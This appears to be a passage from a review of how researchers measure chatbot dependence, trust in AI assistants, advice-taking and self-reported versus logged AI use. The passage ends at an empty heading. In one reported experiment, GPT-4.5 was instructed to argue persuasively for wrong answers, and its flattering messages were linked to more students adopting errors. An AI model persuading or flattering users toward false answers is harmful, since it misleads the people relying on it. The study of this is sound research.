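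Tiring and İslamoğlu's results also cast doubt on the use of a single total score. Alpha was 0.91 among their 301 Turkish adults, but the comparative fit index for a one-factor model was only 0.82, well below the usual 0.90. The correlations between items may explain the poor fit. The first four items correlate with one another at 0.55 on average and the next six at 0.72, but the average correlation between the two sets is 0.39. Tiring and İslamoğlu still call the scale valid, though they suggest that future studies try a two-factor model. Their sample was also odd for a study of excessive use. About 35 percent reported zero hours of ChatGPT use, and the item averages add up to about 17, close to the bottom of the range.

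Chen and colleagues developed the Conversational AI Dependence Scale because they thought existing adaptations relied too much on single total scores and neglected features specific to AI, such as cognitive outsourcing (letting the program do one's thinking). They asked 64 students to rate their dependence on conversational AI from 1 to 9, then interviewed the 31 who rated themselves above the average of 7.88. They interviewed nobody with a low rating, so they couldn't determine which experiences distinguish dependent users from people who simply use AI a lot.

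The researchers drew on the interviews and several older addiction scales to write 51 items on eight topics. Factor analysis left 20 items in four factors: uncontrollability (frequent use and growing tolerance), withdrawal symptoms (unpleasant feelings when, for example, the network fails), mood modification (using AI to feel better), and negative impact (conflict with relationships and other activities, and declining social competence). A four-factor model fit the second sample adequately, with a comparative fit index of 0.92. Cognitive outsourcing did not emerge as a separate factor, although the researchers had developed the new scale partly because earlier ones neglected it.

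The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale covers excessive trust in a chatbot's answers, compulsive consultation, and difficulty functioning without it, so its total score combines an attitude, a behavior and a state. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) tested a Spanish version on 200 students from one city and found that a one-factor model fit acceptably and that alpha was 0.83. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher than the others, but the association did not hold after the researchers adjusted for background and field of study. They found no significant association with depressive symptoms. A sample of this size could have missed a weak relationship, but a scale that mainly detected people in distress should have produced a clearer one.

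Researchers also disagree about what a high score on this scale means. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* interprets it as a degree of reliance and explicitly not as evidence of addiction or problematic use. This cautious reading doesn't suit every item. The six-item short form used in *Beyond Overlap* includes an item about struggling to limit one's time with chatbots, and a person who strongly agrees with it is reporting more than reliance.

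### Eighteen points, two different lives

Two hypothetical people complete a six-item Bergen-type scale, rating each item from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). Ravi is a programmer whose employer expects him to write code with an AI assistant. Lena talks to a chatbot late into the night, has missed shifts because of it, and has tried several times to stop.

| Component | Ravi | Lena |
|---|---|---|
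| Salience | 5: he plans each working day around the assistant | 2: she seldom thinks about the chatbot before evening |
| Tolerance | 5: he gives it bigger jobs every month | 2: her sessions are no longer than they were last year |
| Mood modification | 2: he is sometimes relieved when it finds a bug | 3: it calms her on bad nights |
| Withdrawal | 4: outages close to a deadline make him tense | 3: she is restless on some evenings without it |
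| Conflict | 1: it costs him nothing outside work | 4: she oversleeps and misses shifts |
| Relapse | 1: he has never tried to cut down | 4: her attempts to stop keep failing |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

Both average 3.0, so researchers who combine the six items into one index, as in the two generative AI studies above, would treat them as equally problematic users. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because a person in trouble can score far below one who isn't. If Ravi answered 5 to the first four items, his total would be 22, while someone who answered 5 on conflict and relapse and 1 on everything else would total only 14.

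Adding up item scores is a problem because high scores on salience and tolerance can make up for the absence of harm. A clinician would require impairment. For gaming disorder, the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, requires impaired control, growing priority of gaming over other activities, and continuation despite negative consequences, normally for at least 12 months and with impaired functioning in daily life. Under an equivalent rule for chatbots, Ravi would not count as a case however high he scored on salience, but Lena might.

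Even then, one conflict item would be a weak basis for a decision about Lena. Someone would have to ask how many shifts she missed and whether she slept badly before she started using a chatbot. Vasiliu warns that current diagnostic methods often fail to distinguish problematic internet use that is a disorder in its own right from use that results from depression, anxiety or trauma.

### How much salience and tolerance reveal

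Ravi's high scores come mostly from salience and tolerance, and a large study found evidence that these two are poor signs of a problem. In *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior*, Maurage, Billieux and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed answers to a social media disorder scale from 190,335 students in 40 countries, with an average age of 13.6. In most regions, a model with one factor for salience and tolerance and another for the remaining criteria fit better than a single-factor model. The second factor was weakly associated with psychological problems, sleep problems and life satisfaction, while the associations for salience and tolerance were negligible or not significant.

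Using two factors instead of one raised the comparative fit index only from 0.978 to 0.981, so on that evidence alone a researcher could reasonably keep one factor. The different associations with sleep and well-being are a better argument for separating the two groups of criteria. However, the respondents were young teenagers using social media, and adults using an assistant for work could differ in either direction.

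Chen and colleagues' data contain a similar pattern for conversational AI. These are the correlations of their four factors with how often students said they used it and with scores on the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale:

| Factor | Frequency of AI use | Social media addiction |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollability (including tolerance) | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Mood modification | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Withdrawal symptoms | 0.20 | 0.52 |
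| Negative impact | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Uncontrollability and mood modification correlate mainly with frequent use, whereas withdrawal and negative impact correlate mainly with problems elsewhere. Some of the higher correlations could be due to overlap, because the social media scale also has items on withdrawal and conflict. But it has items on tolerance and mood modification too, so overlap should have raised the correlations for all four subscores. The students estimated their own frequency of use, and the correlations can't show whether AI caused any of the problems. They do suggest that the four subscores are more informative than the total score, and that withdrawal is a better warning sign than Ravi's case implies, at least among students.

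### Why these scales have no clinical cut-off

Barrios and colleagues state that the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off points, and they treat its score as a matter of degree. Their study also used the PHQ-2, a two-item depression questionnaire that does have a cut-off. A score of 3 or more identifies about 83 percent of people with major depression and correctly rules out about 92 percent of those without it. Researchers could calculate these figures because clinicians can diagnose depression independently of the questionnaire. As Vasiliu notes, neither the DSM-5-TR nor the ICD-11 recognizes a disorder of chatbot use, so there is not yet an established diagnosis against which to set a threshold for the chatbot scale.

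Researchers still report what percentage of students are dependent on AI. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17 percent were dependent at first and 24 percent a semester later, and a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 33 percent had addictive patterns of use. Chen and colleagues describe dependence among Chinese college students as relatively high. Such figures can be useful for comparing groups that answered the same questions, but nobody knows how many of these students a clinician would consider ill.

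Even with a validated cut-off, most of the people a scale flags could be false alarms if serious problems are rare. If 2 percent of users had a serious problem, a chatbot scale that performed as well as the PHQ-2 would identify about 17 of the 20 affected people in a group of 1,000. It would also flag 8 percent of the other 980, or about 78 people, so about four in five of those flagged would be false alarms. That might be tolerable if a flag led to a short conversation with a counselor, but much less so if it led to restricted access.

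The order of severity is also unsettled. Vasiliu describes a pyramid with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top. But Vasiliu defines problematic use by impairment or distress, and dependence as a perceived need that may involve no clear impairment. Ravi would meet the definition of dependence without meeting the definition of problematic use, which dependence is supposed to include.

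### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object to applying addiction criteria to chatbot use. They count at least four ChatGPT addiction scales, all based on criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behavior addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and that research on chatbots does not provide it. They also point out that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics, especially when people adopted them suddenly and changed their daily routines. They fear that the addiction label will lead to unnecessary treatment and to excessive regulation of useful tools.

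Their criticism of the scales is sound because of people like Ravi, but it does not show that nobody is addicted. Bursa's *Study: AI chatbots are not addictive*, a newspaper article about the paper, reported that the researchers categorically refuted the idea that chatbots are addictive. A lack of good evidence for a disorder does not show that it doesn't exist, and surveys that never measured impairment properly could not have found much of it.

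Some of the disagreement is about what "addiction" means. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) argue that personal, validating and immediate responses could lead users to lose track of time and neglect other priorities. They concede that fears about addictive AI lack sufficient evidence so far, and they use "addiction" to mean a tendency toward dependent behavior, not a diagnosis. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues could accept most of that and still reject a questionnaire that claims to detect addicts. Yankouskaya also worked on LLM-D12, which was deliberately designed without addiction symptoms as its starting point.

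Chen and colleagues' scale, published a few months after the critique, partly answers it, because negative impact makes up a quarter of the scale's structure. Students with higher scores in their survey also reported lower well-being. But the students reported both the harm and its supposed cause in the same questionnaire, so the critics could fairly say that evidence of impairment is still lacking.

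Shen and colleagues analyzed 334 entries from 14 Reddit forums in which users described addictive use of chatbots, including conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after attempts to stop. Salience and tolerance can have innocent explanations when someone uses a chatbot for work, but repeated failure to quit despite wanting to is harder to explain innocently. The researchers distinguish three types of addictive use, which they call Escapist Roleplay, Pseudosocial Companion and Epistemic Rabbit Hole. They argue that critics are right to worry about treating everyday behavior as illness, but that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people.

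The accounts are good evidence that some users feel out of control and suffer for it, but poor evidence of how many do, because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". During the search, they also counted a post as relevant only if it was consistent with definitions of behavioral addiction, so the symptoms unsurprisingly match those definitions. Two of the three types concern role-play and companionship, and much of the discussion of addiction is about Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. The findings may not apply well to someone who asks an assistant for code. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which people who used chatbots mainly to find information reported greater well-being.

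Addiction-like use can also occur with general-purpose assistants. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two characters resembling caring sisters and excluded romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. A measure based on amount of use would probably have missed him, since two hours a day would be unremarkable for a programmer. A clinician who had dismissed chatbot addiction as a moral panic might also have missed him.

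The two sides therefore warn about harm to different people. An inflated score could lead to treatment or restrictions for people like Ravi, while refusing to look for a problem could leave people like Lena without help. Researchers can address both concerns by using a questionnaire only to decide whom to interview and then asking about impairment directly. For social media, Amendola, Hengartner and Wakefield have explored an alternative to substance-use criteria called the harmful dysfunction analysis, in which a condition is a disorder only if something in the person's psychological functioning has failed and the failure does harm. Ravi would not be counted as having a disorder under this analysis, because nothing in his psychological functioning has failed.

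### What the word "addiction" does to answers

Another complication is that the addiction label itself may affect how people see their behavior. Ian Anderson of Caltech and Wendy Wood of the University of Southern California studied this with Instagram users in a paper in *Scientific Reports*. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, they asked 380 American adults whether they felt addicted to Instagram, then assessed symptoms such as loss of control, cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. Eighteen percent felt at least somewhat addicted, but only 2 percent had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 59 and 9 percent.

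Anderson and Wood suspected that the news media had taught people to call extensive social media use an addiction. In American articles from November 2021 to November 2024, they found 4,383 that used "addiction" for such use and 50 that used "habit". In an experiment with 824 adults, when they encouraged participants to think of their Instagram use as addictive, for example by suggesting that frequent use might be an addiction, most readily adopted that view, including many who had no real symptoms.

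Self-reports of AI addiction are probably also susceptible to suggestion. People have no clear internal standard for being "addicted" or "dependent", and a suggestion can supply one whatever the product. Questions that ask directly about the label are the most susceptible. Chen and colleagues chose their interviewees by asking "To what extent do you feel dependent on CAI?", so a student who had just read an alarming article about chatbots could have rated herself higher without using them any differently. Suggestion could also influence Reddit users who describe themselves as addicted, although it is a less plausible explanation for a specific account of harm.

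The effect may not be as large for AI assistants. Few people need Instagram for their jobs, whereas Ravi can explain his heavy use by his work and might reject the label. The results also concern how people judged themselves overall, so they don't show that the word would change answers to an item about a particular event, such as a failed attempt to cut down. The 2 percent figure comes from a symptom assessment with the same difficulties as the chatbot scales, so it isn't a measure of true addiction against which to test AI users.

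To test whether the word "addiction" in a survey's title affects answers, researchers could randomly assign regular ChatGPT users to complete the same items under the title "ChatGPT Addiction Survey" or "ChatGPT Habits Survey", then compare the answers item by item. If the addiction title raised reported feelings of dependence but hardly changed answers about conflict and relapse, researchers would have reason to trust the conflict and relapse answers more when AI addiction is in the news.

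## Trust ratings compared with advice-taking

Unlike addiction scales, trust scales consist mostly of items about the system rather than the respondent, so people can answer them without admitting anything about themselves. Researchers often hope that the answers will also show who follows the system's advice. They can test this by giving people advice in an experiment and recording what they do with it.

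### The Trust in Automation Scale and its short form

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the Trust in Automation Scale in 2000, and it is still the most common trust questionnaire in research on AI. They grouped words that people associate with trust in machines, then wrote 12 items based on the groups. Respondents rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven items express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". The other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Many researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items, then average all 12.

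*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trust scores change when a system becomes more or less trustworthy. In one story, a virtual assistant helps the reader choose a phone plan. Some participants read that its last recommendation had suited them well, and others read that it had left them with poor reception and too little data for six months. Average trust was 5.0 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. In another version, trust averaged 2.8 when the assistant had secretly put plans from paying companies at the top of its list and 5.1 when it had ranked plans by quality alone. Stories about a self-driving car, a medical app and a flight-booking app produced similarly large differences.

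Twelve items are too many to ask after every piece of advice, so McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version, the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS):

- "I am confident in the AI assistant"
- "The AI assistant is reliable"
- "I can trust the AI assistant"

Scores on the short form, the S-TIAS, changed at least as much as scores on the full scale. When the assistant's past performance varied, average scores went from 2.66 to 5.22 on the S-TIAS and from 3.45 to 5.05 on the full scale. When its honesty about sponsorship varied, they went from 2.92 to 5.30 on the S-TIAS and from 3.19 to 4.79 on the full scale. One likely reason is that the short form omits weak items such as "I am familiar with the system", which correlated at only 0.33 to 0.39 with the rest of the scale. It also omits every item about distrust.

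That omission matters if distrust is more than a lack of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (*To Trust or Distrust AI*, 2025) showed 1,485 Americans videos of AI systems that worked well or badly, including a chatbot that claimed 50 was bigger than 5,000. The trust items averaged 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the inaccurate one. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fit the answers better than a single-factor model (comparative fit index 0.95 versus 0.89), so Scharowski and colleagues advise against combining the items into a single total. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but kept the total, partly because the split may only reflect the negative wording of the distrust items. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the Jian scale with another trust scale and concluded that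 they measure different things, so studies that use different trust scales may not be comparable.

None of these results show that people with high scores follow advice. McGrath and colleagues compared S-TIAS scores with intentions, which they measured using statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". S-TIAS scores, the version of the story and some background variables together accounted for 85 percent of the variance in intentions in one study and 88 percent in another. But the participants only read about an assistant, so they had no advice to follow or reject. Someone who has just said she can trust an imaginary assistant will probably also say she would follow its recommendations. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions and recommend further research on actual behavior.

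### How researchers calculate advice-taking

When advice is a number, researchers can calculate how far a person moves toward it, which they call the weight of advice. Suppose Nora estimates that a program will cost £40 million, the assistant says £80 million, and she settles on £70 million:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75

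A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. If the advice equals her first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The formula doesn't include the true cost. If the program eventually costs £45 million, the advice made her estimate worse, but the weight is still 0.75.

When advice is a choice between options, researchers measure advice-taking by counting cases. Suppose Nora sorts 40 consultation responses into those for and against a proposal. For each response, she first decides on her own, then sees the assistant's answer, and then gives a final answer.

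| Nora's first answer | Assistant's answer | Cases | What Nora does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 18 | Keeps her answer in all 18 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | Switches in 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Switches in 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Keeps her answer in both |

Researchers could summarize these results in at least five ways. Schemmer and colleagues proposed the last two measures in the table, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

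| Measure | Formula | Nora's result | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the assistant's / all cases | 33/40 = 0.83 | A discrete recommendation |
| Switch rate | Switches to the assistant's answer / cases where her first answer differed from it | 13/20 = 0.65 | A discrete recommendation and a first answer |
| Overreliance rate | Wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations | 6/10 = 0.60 | A discrete recommendation and a known truth |
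| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the right answer / cases where she was wrong at first and the assistant was right | 9/12 = 0.75 | A discrete recommendation, a first answer and a known truth |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept / cases where she was right at first and the assistant was wrong | 4/8 = 0.50 | A discrete recommendation, a first answer and a known truth |

Nora's agreement rate of 0.83 overstates her deference, because in 20 of the 33 cases where she agreed with the assistant, she had reached the same answer alone. Her overreliance rate has a similar flaw, because it includes two mistakes she had made before seeing the assistant's answer.

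Schemmer's two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, separate the assistant's help from its harm. The assistant led her to correct nine errors and make four new ones, so she went from 26 to 31 correct answers out of 40, one more than the assistant's 30. A person who always followed the assistant would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and a person who never followed it would score the reverse. Only someone who always recognized which answer was right would score 1 on both.

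### How strongly trust correlates with reliance

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues for measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing behavior. Using separate measures would matter little if people who reported more trust also relied more on AI, since either measure could then replace the other.

On average, trust in automation is only weakly associated with reliance on it. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and behavior such as acting on the automation's advice, which they call dependence rather than reliance. They concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. An earlier review in Patton's dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), gives an average correlation of 0.15, with results from −0.23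 to 0.71. At that average, differences in trust account for about 2 percent of the variance in reliance.

The range of correlations exaggerates how much the studies differ, because the lowest comes from 18 people and the highest from six. The five correlations from samples of 120 or more run from 0.09 to 0.44, which suggests a real but modest association. Most of this research was on older automation such as alarms and detection aids, so the exact figures may not apply to conversational assistants.

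Patton found that people who trusted automation more tended to monitor it less, as measured by eye movements. The correlation was −0.31, but the sample was very small. If this holds for AI assistants, a trust score may indicate whether someone checks an assistant's summary somewhat better than whether they use it.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 participants to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants looked at the grades and background of 15 students and decided whether each was likely to graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the other half had to give their own answer first. Participants were not told the correct answers during the task, and everyone completed a trust questionnaire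 at the end.

Participants agreed with the AI 73 percent of the time. Those who had given a first answer switched to the AI's answer in 35 percent of the cases where the two differed. Trust ratings correlated at 0.25 with both rates, explaining about 6 percent of the variance in each. The two rates correlated at 0.70 with each other, partly because every switch also counts as an agreement.

Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are distinct constructs. The low correlations alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because 15 decisions give a noisy measure of anyone's behavior. If every participant had had a 73 percent chance of agreeing with each prediction, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.11 in their agreement rates, close to the observed 0.125. Luck probably mattered less than this calculation implies, since some students' cases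 were easier than others, but no questionnaire could correlate strongly with such a noisy rate.

Better evidence comes from factors that affected one measure and not the other. Participants who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much. Having to answer first didn't change trust overall, but it made people accept more of the AI's wrong predictions. Similarly, in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), trust ratings followed the automated system's performance, while agreement with it depended on whether people had started out overtrusting or undertrusting it.

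Researchers need a participant's first answer to calculate a switch rate or either of Schemmer's measures, but asking for one may change the behavior they are trying to measure. An earlier experiment found that answering first reduced overreliance, so researchers can't simply apply a standard correction.

### An assistant that was always wrong

In Spillner's experiment, the AI was usually right, so following it despite some distrust was often sensible. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) also tested assistants that had given only wrong answers.

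The participants were American undergraduates, who first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the first four chats, it argued for the right answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful), depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's first answer to a question the student had been very unsure about.

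In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every chat. In the second, 128 students did not get this feedback. At the end, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the assistant's recommendations in a real situation. This rating is closer to a measure of intention than of trust.

| Assistant in the first four chats | Followed in the fifth chat, with feedback | Rating, with feedback | Followed in the fifth chat, without feedback | Rating, without feedback |
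|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 95% | 4.1 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Mixed | 80% | 3.9 | 88% | 3.9 |
| Unhelpful | 61% | 2.5 | 89% | 3.9 |

Students who received feedback rated their trust in the unhelpful assistant at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 percent adopted its answer in the fifth chat. The assistant had been wrong on all four earlier two-choice questions, so its advice was arguably a reason to choose the other option.

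The contrast between 2.5 and 61 percent is smaller than it looks. The students were so unsure of their first answers that Jones and colleagues would have expected about 40 percent to switch by chance. The rating was about real situations, whereas a mistake in the experiment had no consequences. Students also learned the correct answer to the fifth question after making their choice but before giving the rating. A student can sensibly act on advice in a quiz and say ten minutes later that she wouldn't act on it in real life.

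The first experiment also provides evidence that trust ratings can reflect behavior. When students received feedback, the helpful assistant ranked first and the unhelpful one last in both trust ratings and advice-taking. However, the helpful and mixed assistants received nearly the same ratings (4.1 and 3.9), though students followed the mixed one 15 percentage points less often.

A later experiment, again with feedback, found a closer match between trust ratings and advice-taking. American adults received advice from GPT-5 or another person, without being told which. When GPT-5 had been right in all four earlier chats, participants followed its advice in 90 percent of final chats and rated their trust at 5.4. When it had been right in half, they followed it in 55 percent and rated their trust at 4.0. For human advisers, a better record made no significant difference to either measure. Jones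 and colleagues conclude that self-reports mostly tracked reliance. If staff regularly find out whether advice was correct, an employer could probably learn from their ratings which of two assistants they follow more.

Without feedback, students followed all three assistants about equally often, and their ratings of the assistants did not differ significantly. But they estimated that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often than the other two. They may have noticed errors without becoming more cautious. Or they may have judged the assistant by their own earlier choices, since they had rejected more of the unhelpful assistant's arguments in the first four chats, when they were more confident. Either way, the self-reports contained information about the assistant's quality that the final decisions did not.

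These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether the students who gave the lowest ratings were the ones who resisted the advice. Ratings also can't be converted into rates of following the advice, because an average rating of 3.9 went with a rate of 80 percent when there was feedback and 88 or 89 percent when there wasn't.

### Why people follow advice they distrust

Trust ratings and advice-taking can differ partly because people compare the assistant with themselves. Suppose Nora believes the assistant is right about 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If she is 55 percent sure of her own answer, following the assistant gives her a slightly better chance of being right. If she is 90 percent sure, she should keep her own answer. She trusts the assistant equally in both cases but follows its advice only in the first.

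Patton found this pattern in an experiment on managing a warehouse, in which people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues also fits this pattern. They chose a final question that each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent. An unhelpful assistant then persuaded only 21 percent of students who had received feedback, compared with 61 percent in the first experiment, where confidence averaged 21 percent. The two experiments differed in other ways, so confidence may not explain the whole difference.

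Difficult tasks can increase reliance by lowering self-confidence, but they don't always. In Patton's warehouse experiment, a harder version of the task changed neither self-confidence nor use of the automation. In a later experiment, people's use of automation depended on how demanding they found the task. Two people with equal trust in an assistant may therefore rely on it differently because one finds the work harder.

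Checking an AI's output takes effort, so someone on a deadline may forward a summary they half distrust. Patton suggests that people with a heavy workload may have to rely on automation whether they trust it or not, although the few studies that varied workload gave mixed results. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but students who claimed expertise in the subject were not. Asking people how much they know would therefore be a poor way to find those who can resist bad advice.

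The stakes also vary between decisions. Nora might take the assistant's advice on where to have lunch without checking it, but check every figure that goes to a minister. If she rates her trust in it 5 out of 7, nobody can tell which use she had in mind. Experiments add to this problem because their stakes are usually low. Spillner's participants made decisions with no real consequences, and the students in Jones's experiments earned nothing for correct answers. People might be less likely to follow an assistant they distrust when mistakes have serious consequences, but neither study tested that.

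Finally, a trust rating is a general judgment, whereas people decide whether to take advice in response to a particular argument. In the third experiment, 42 percent of students adopted the assistant's wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17 percent of those who saw only a one-line statement of the answer. Students were more likely to adopt the wrong answer when the assistant's first message flattered them, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't say that it caused the difference. A person could therefore sincerely rate the assistant as unreliable and still accept a fluent but wrong explanation from it later.

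Low trust combined with high reliance can also be a problem in itself. Patton notes that people who have to use a system they distrust may feel stressed and divert attention they need for other work to monitoring it. Behavioral measures alone would miss this, because comfortable and reluctant users who rely on the system equally would get the same score. Spillner and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both trust and behavior.

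### Why these measures fit writing and coding poorly

The formulas suit experiments in which a person answers, receives a recommendation and answers again. Much of Nora's work with her assistant doesn't follow that sequence. When she asks it to draft a briefing, she has no first version of her own to compare with the final one. Researchers could have her write one, but then they would no longer be studying what happens when she delegates the first draft.

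A draft also differs from a single recommendation because it may contain thirty factual claims, an order of topics, a tone and an overall argument, and it leaves things out. Researchers who counted how many of the assistant's words survived would record heavy reliance if Nora kept almost every sentence but reversed the conclusion. They would record very little if she rewrote every sentence but kept the argument, even though she would have taken more of her thinking from the assistant in that case.

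Repeated prompting makes advice-taking even harder to measure. By the fourth version, the draft includes corrections that Nora asked for, so if she accepts it, she is partly accepting her own changes. If she rarely accepts first drafts, she might be a careful editor, or she might just write vague requests and improve them later.

Programmers can test code, which seems to make it easier to handle, but tests only cover problems that someone thought of, and AI-written code with security holes can pass all of them. Recording whether a programmer accepts a suggestion isn't enough to measure reliance either, because she may accept it as a starting point and rewrite it later. If the assistant completes a whole task by itself, she may review only the result, and there are no separate recommendations to count.

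Researchers could still measure one kind of overreliance by planting errors. If they altered ten figures in the assistant's summaries and four reached Nora's finished briefings, her overreliance rate for those figures would be 0.40. They couldn't tell whether she had failed to check the four figures or had checked and missed the errors. They would also have to deceive her and catch the false figures before anyone else used them. The method only works for errors they can define in advance, so it would work for a cost estimate but not for the message to her sister.

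## Reported use compared with usage logs

People can probably report how much they use an assistant more easily than how much they trust or depend on it. Most studies of AI dependence ask people to estimate their own use and then correlate the estimate with dependence, loneliness or depression. Researchers can check these estimates against usage logs, which automatically record data such as timestamps, messages or browser visits.

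### Estimates of phone and social media use

Researchers compared reported and logged use of older technology well before chatbots became popular. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined 106 results. Sixty-six of these, mostly about phones and covering about 52,000 people, measured the correlation between reported and logged use. It averaged 0.38, so the two shared about 14 percent of their variance.

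The estimates were also inaccurate on average. The mean estimate came within 5 percent of the logged mean in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct the error by scaling everyone's answers down. A correlation doesn't reveal this error. In one small study, 45 people estimated 73 minutes on average when the logged average was 4, yet the correlation between estimated and logged use was 0.87 because people who gave higher estimates generally did use the technology more. Such estimates would be good enough for studying whether heavier users are lonelier, but not for setting a limit in minutes.

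People have trouble recalling things they do often and briefly. Nora may open her AI assistant thirty times a day, sometimes for ten seconds while she is on the phone. She doesn't remember most of these occasions separately, so if someone asks how often she used it last week, she has to guess from what she thinks a normal day is like.

The other 40 results related logged use to scales of problematic use, and the average correlation was only 0.25. A high score is therefore weak evidence of heavy use. This is not necessarily a fault in the scales. Ravi, the programmer who uses an assistant all day without harm, should get a low score despite his heavy use, and a scale that correlated at 0.9 with hours of use would measure little more than hours.

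### AI use in browser histories

McKinley, Markowitz and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for AI in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Use and Its Psychological Correlates via Months of Web-Browsing Data*. They collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the general public, covering more than 14 million website visits. On average, AI sites made up 1 percent of the students' visits and 0.44 percent of the public's.

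The public sample also estimated how often they used AI. Their estimates correlated at 0.329 with their browsing records, which Dolan (2025) describes as moderate in *Most people rarely use AI, and dark personality traits predict who uses it more*. This correlation is close to the average for older media, so people seem to estimate their AI use about as poorly as their phone use.

The low correlation probably has causes besides bad memory. The researchers counted visits to well-known AI websites in Google Chrome, so someone who used ChatGPT mainly through its phone app could truthfully report heavy use but have an almost empty record. Participants might also count AI summaries in search results as AI use, which a list of AI websites would leave out.

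If the browser record correlates at 0.70 with total AI use, and its errors are unrelated to errors of memory, then reported use would correlate with total use at 0.33 / 0.70, or about 0.47. The 0.70 is invented, but any value below 1 would mean people know more about their own use than the correlation of 0.33 suggests.

### Donated ChatGPT histories

Browser histories show that someone visited ChatGPT but not what she typed. For *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, 24 people exported their own chat histories and uploaded them. Researchers call this data donation. Voncken compared the histories with the answers of 24 people who had completed a survey:

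| Measure | Survey answers compared with donated logs |
|---|---|
| Sessions per week | About 2.5 more in the survey |
| Sessions on a typical day | Similar |
| Minutes per session | Similar |
| Typical prompt is a short paragraph | 54 percentage points more common in the survey |
| Typical prompt is one short sentence | 42 percentage points less common in the survey |
| Types of task, such as coding or translation | Median of 2 in the survey and 4 in the logs |

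Voncken concludes that self-reports give a workable signal of how much people use ChatGPT, while logs add detail about how they use it and for what. The conclusion about how much people use it needs caution, because Voncken did not link anyone's answers to a chat history, in order to protect the donors' anonymity. The study therefore compares two groups, whose averages can match even if every individual report is wrong. If one person reported 5 sessions a week and had 20, while another reported 20 and had 5, the average would still be correct.

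The groups were also small, with 24 people in each, so the margin of error for a difference between two percentages can be as much as 28 points either way. The 54-point gap in prompt length is too large to attribute to chance, but the "similar" session lengths could still differ moderately.

Some of the disagreement may come from how Voncken defined the measures. Voncken classified each donor by the median length of all their prompts, including follow-ups such as "make it shorter", but respondents asked about their typical prompt may think only of the request that opens a conversation. The frequency question covered the past seven days, whereas the log figure was a weekly average over the donor's whole history. Anyone whose use had grown would therefore report more sessions than the log average even if they answered accurately.

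The number of task types depended on a program that sorted prompts into categories. Voncken checked 100 prompts by hand and found that the program had labeled about 13 as brainstorming when only three were. Voncken counted a category only if it covered at least five of a donor's prompts and a tenth of the donor's total, which would remove stray errors but not frequent ones. People probably forget some of their uses of ChatGPT, but the true gap may be smaller than two task types versus four.

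### Dependence scores and platform records

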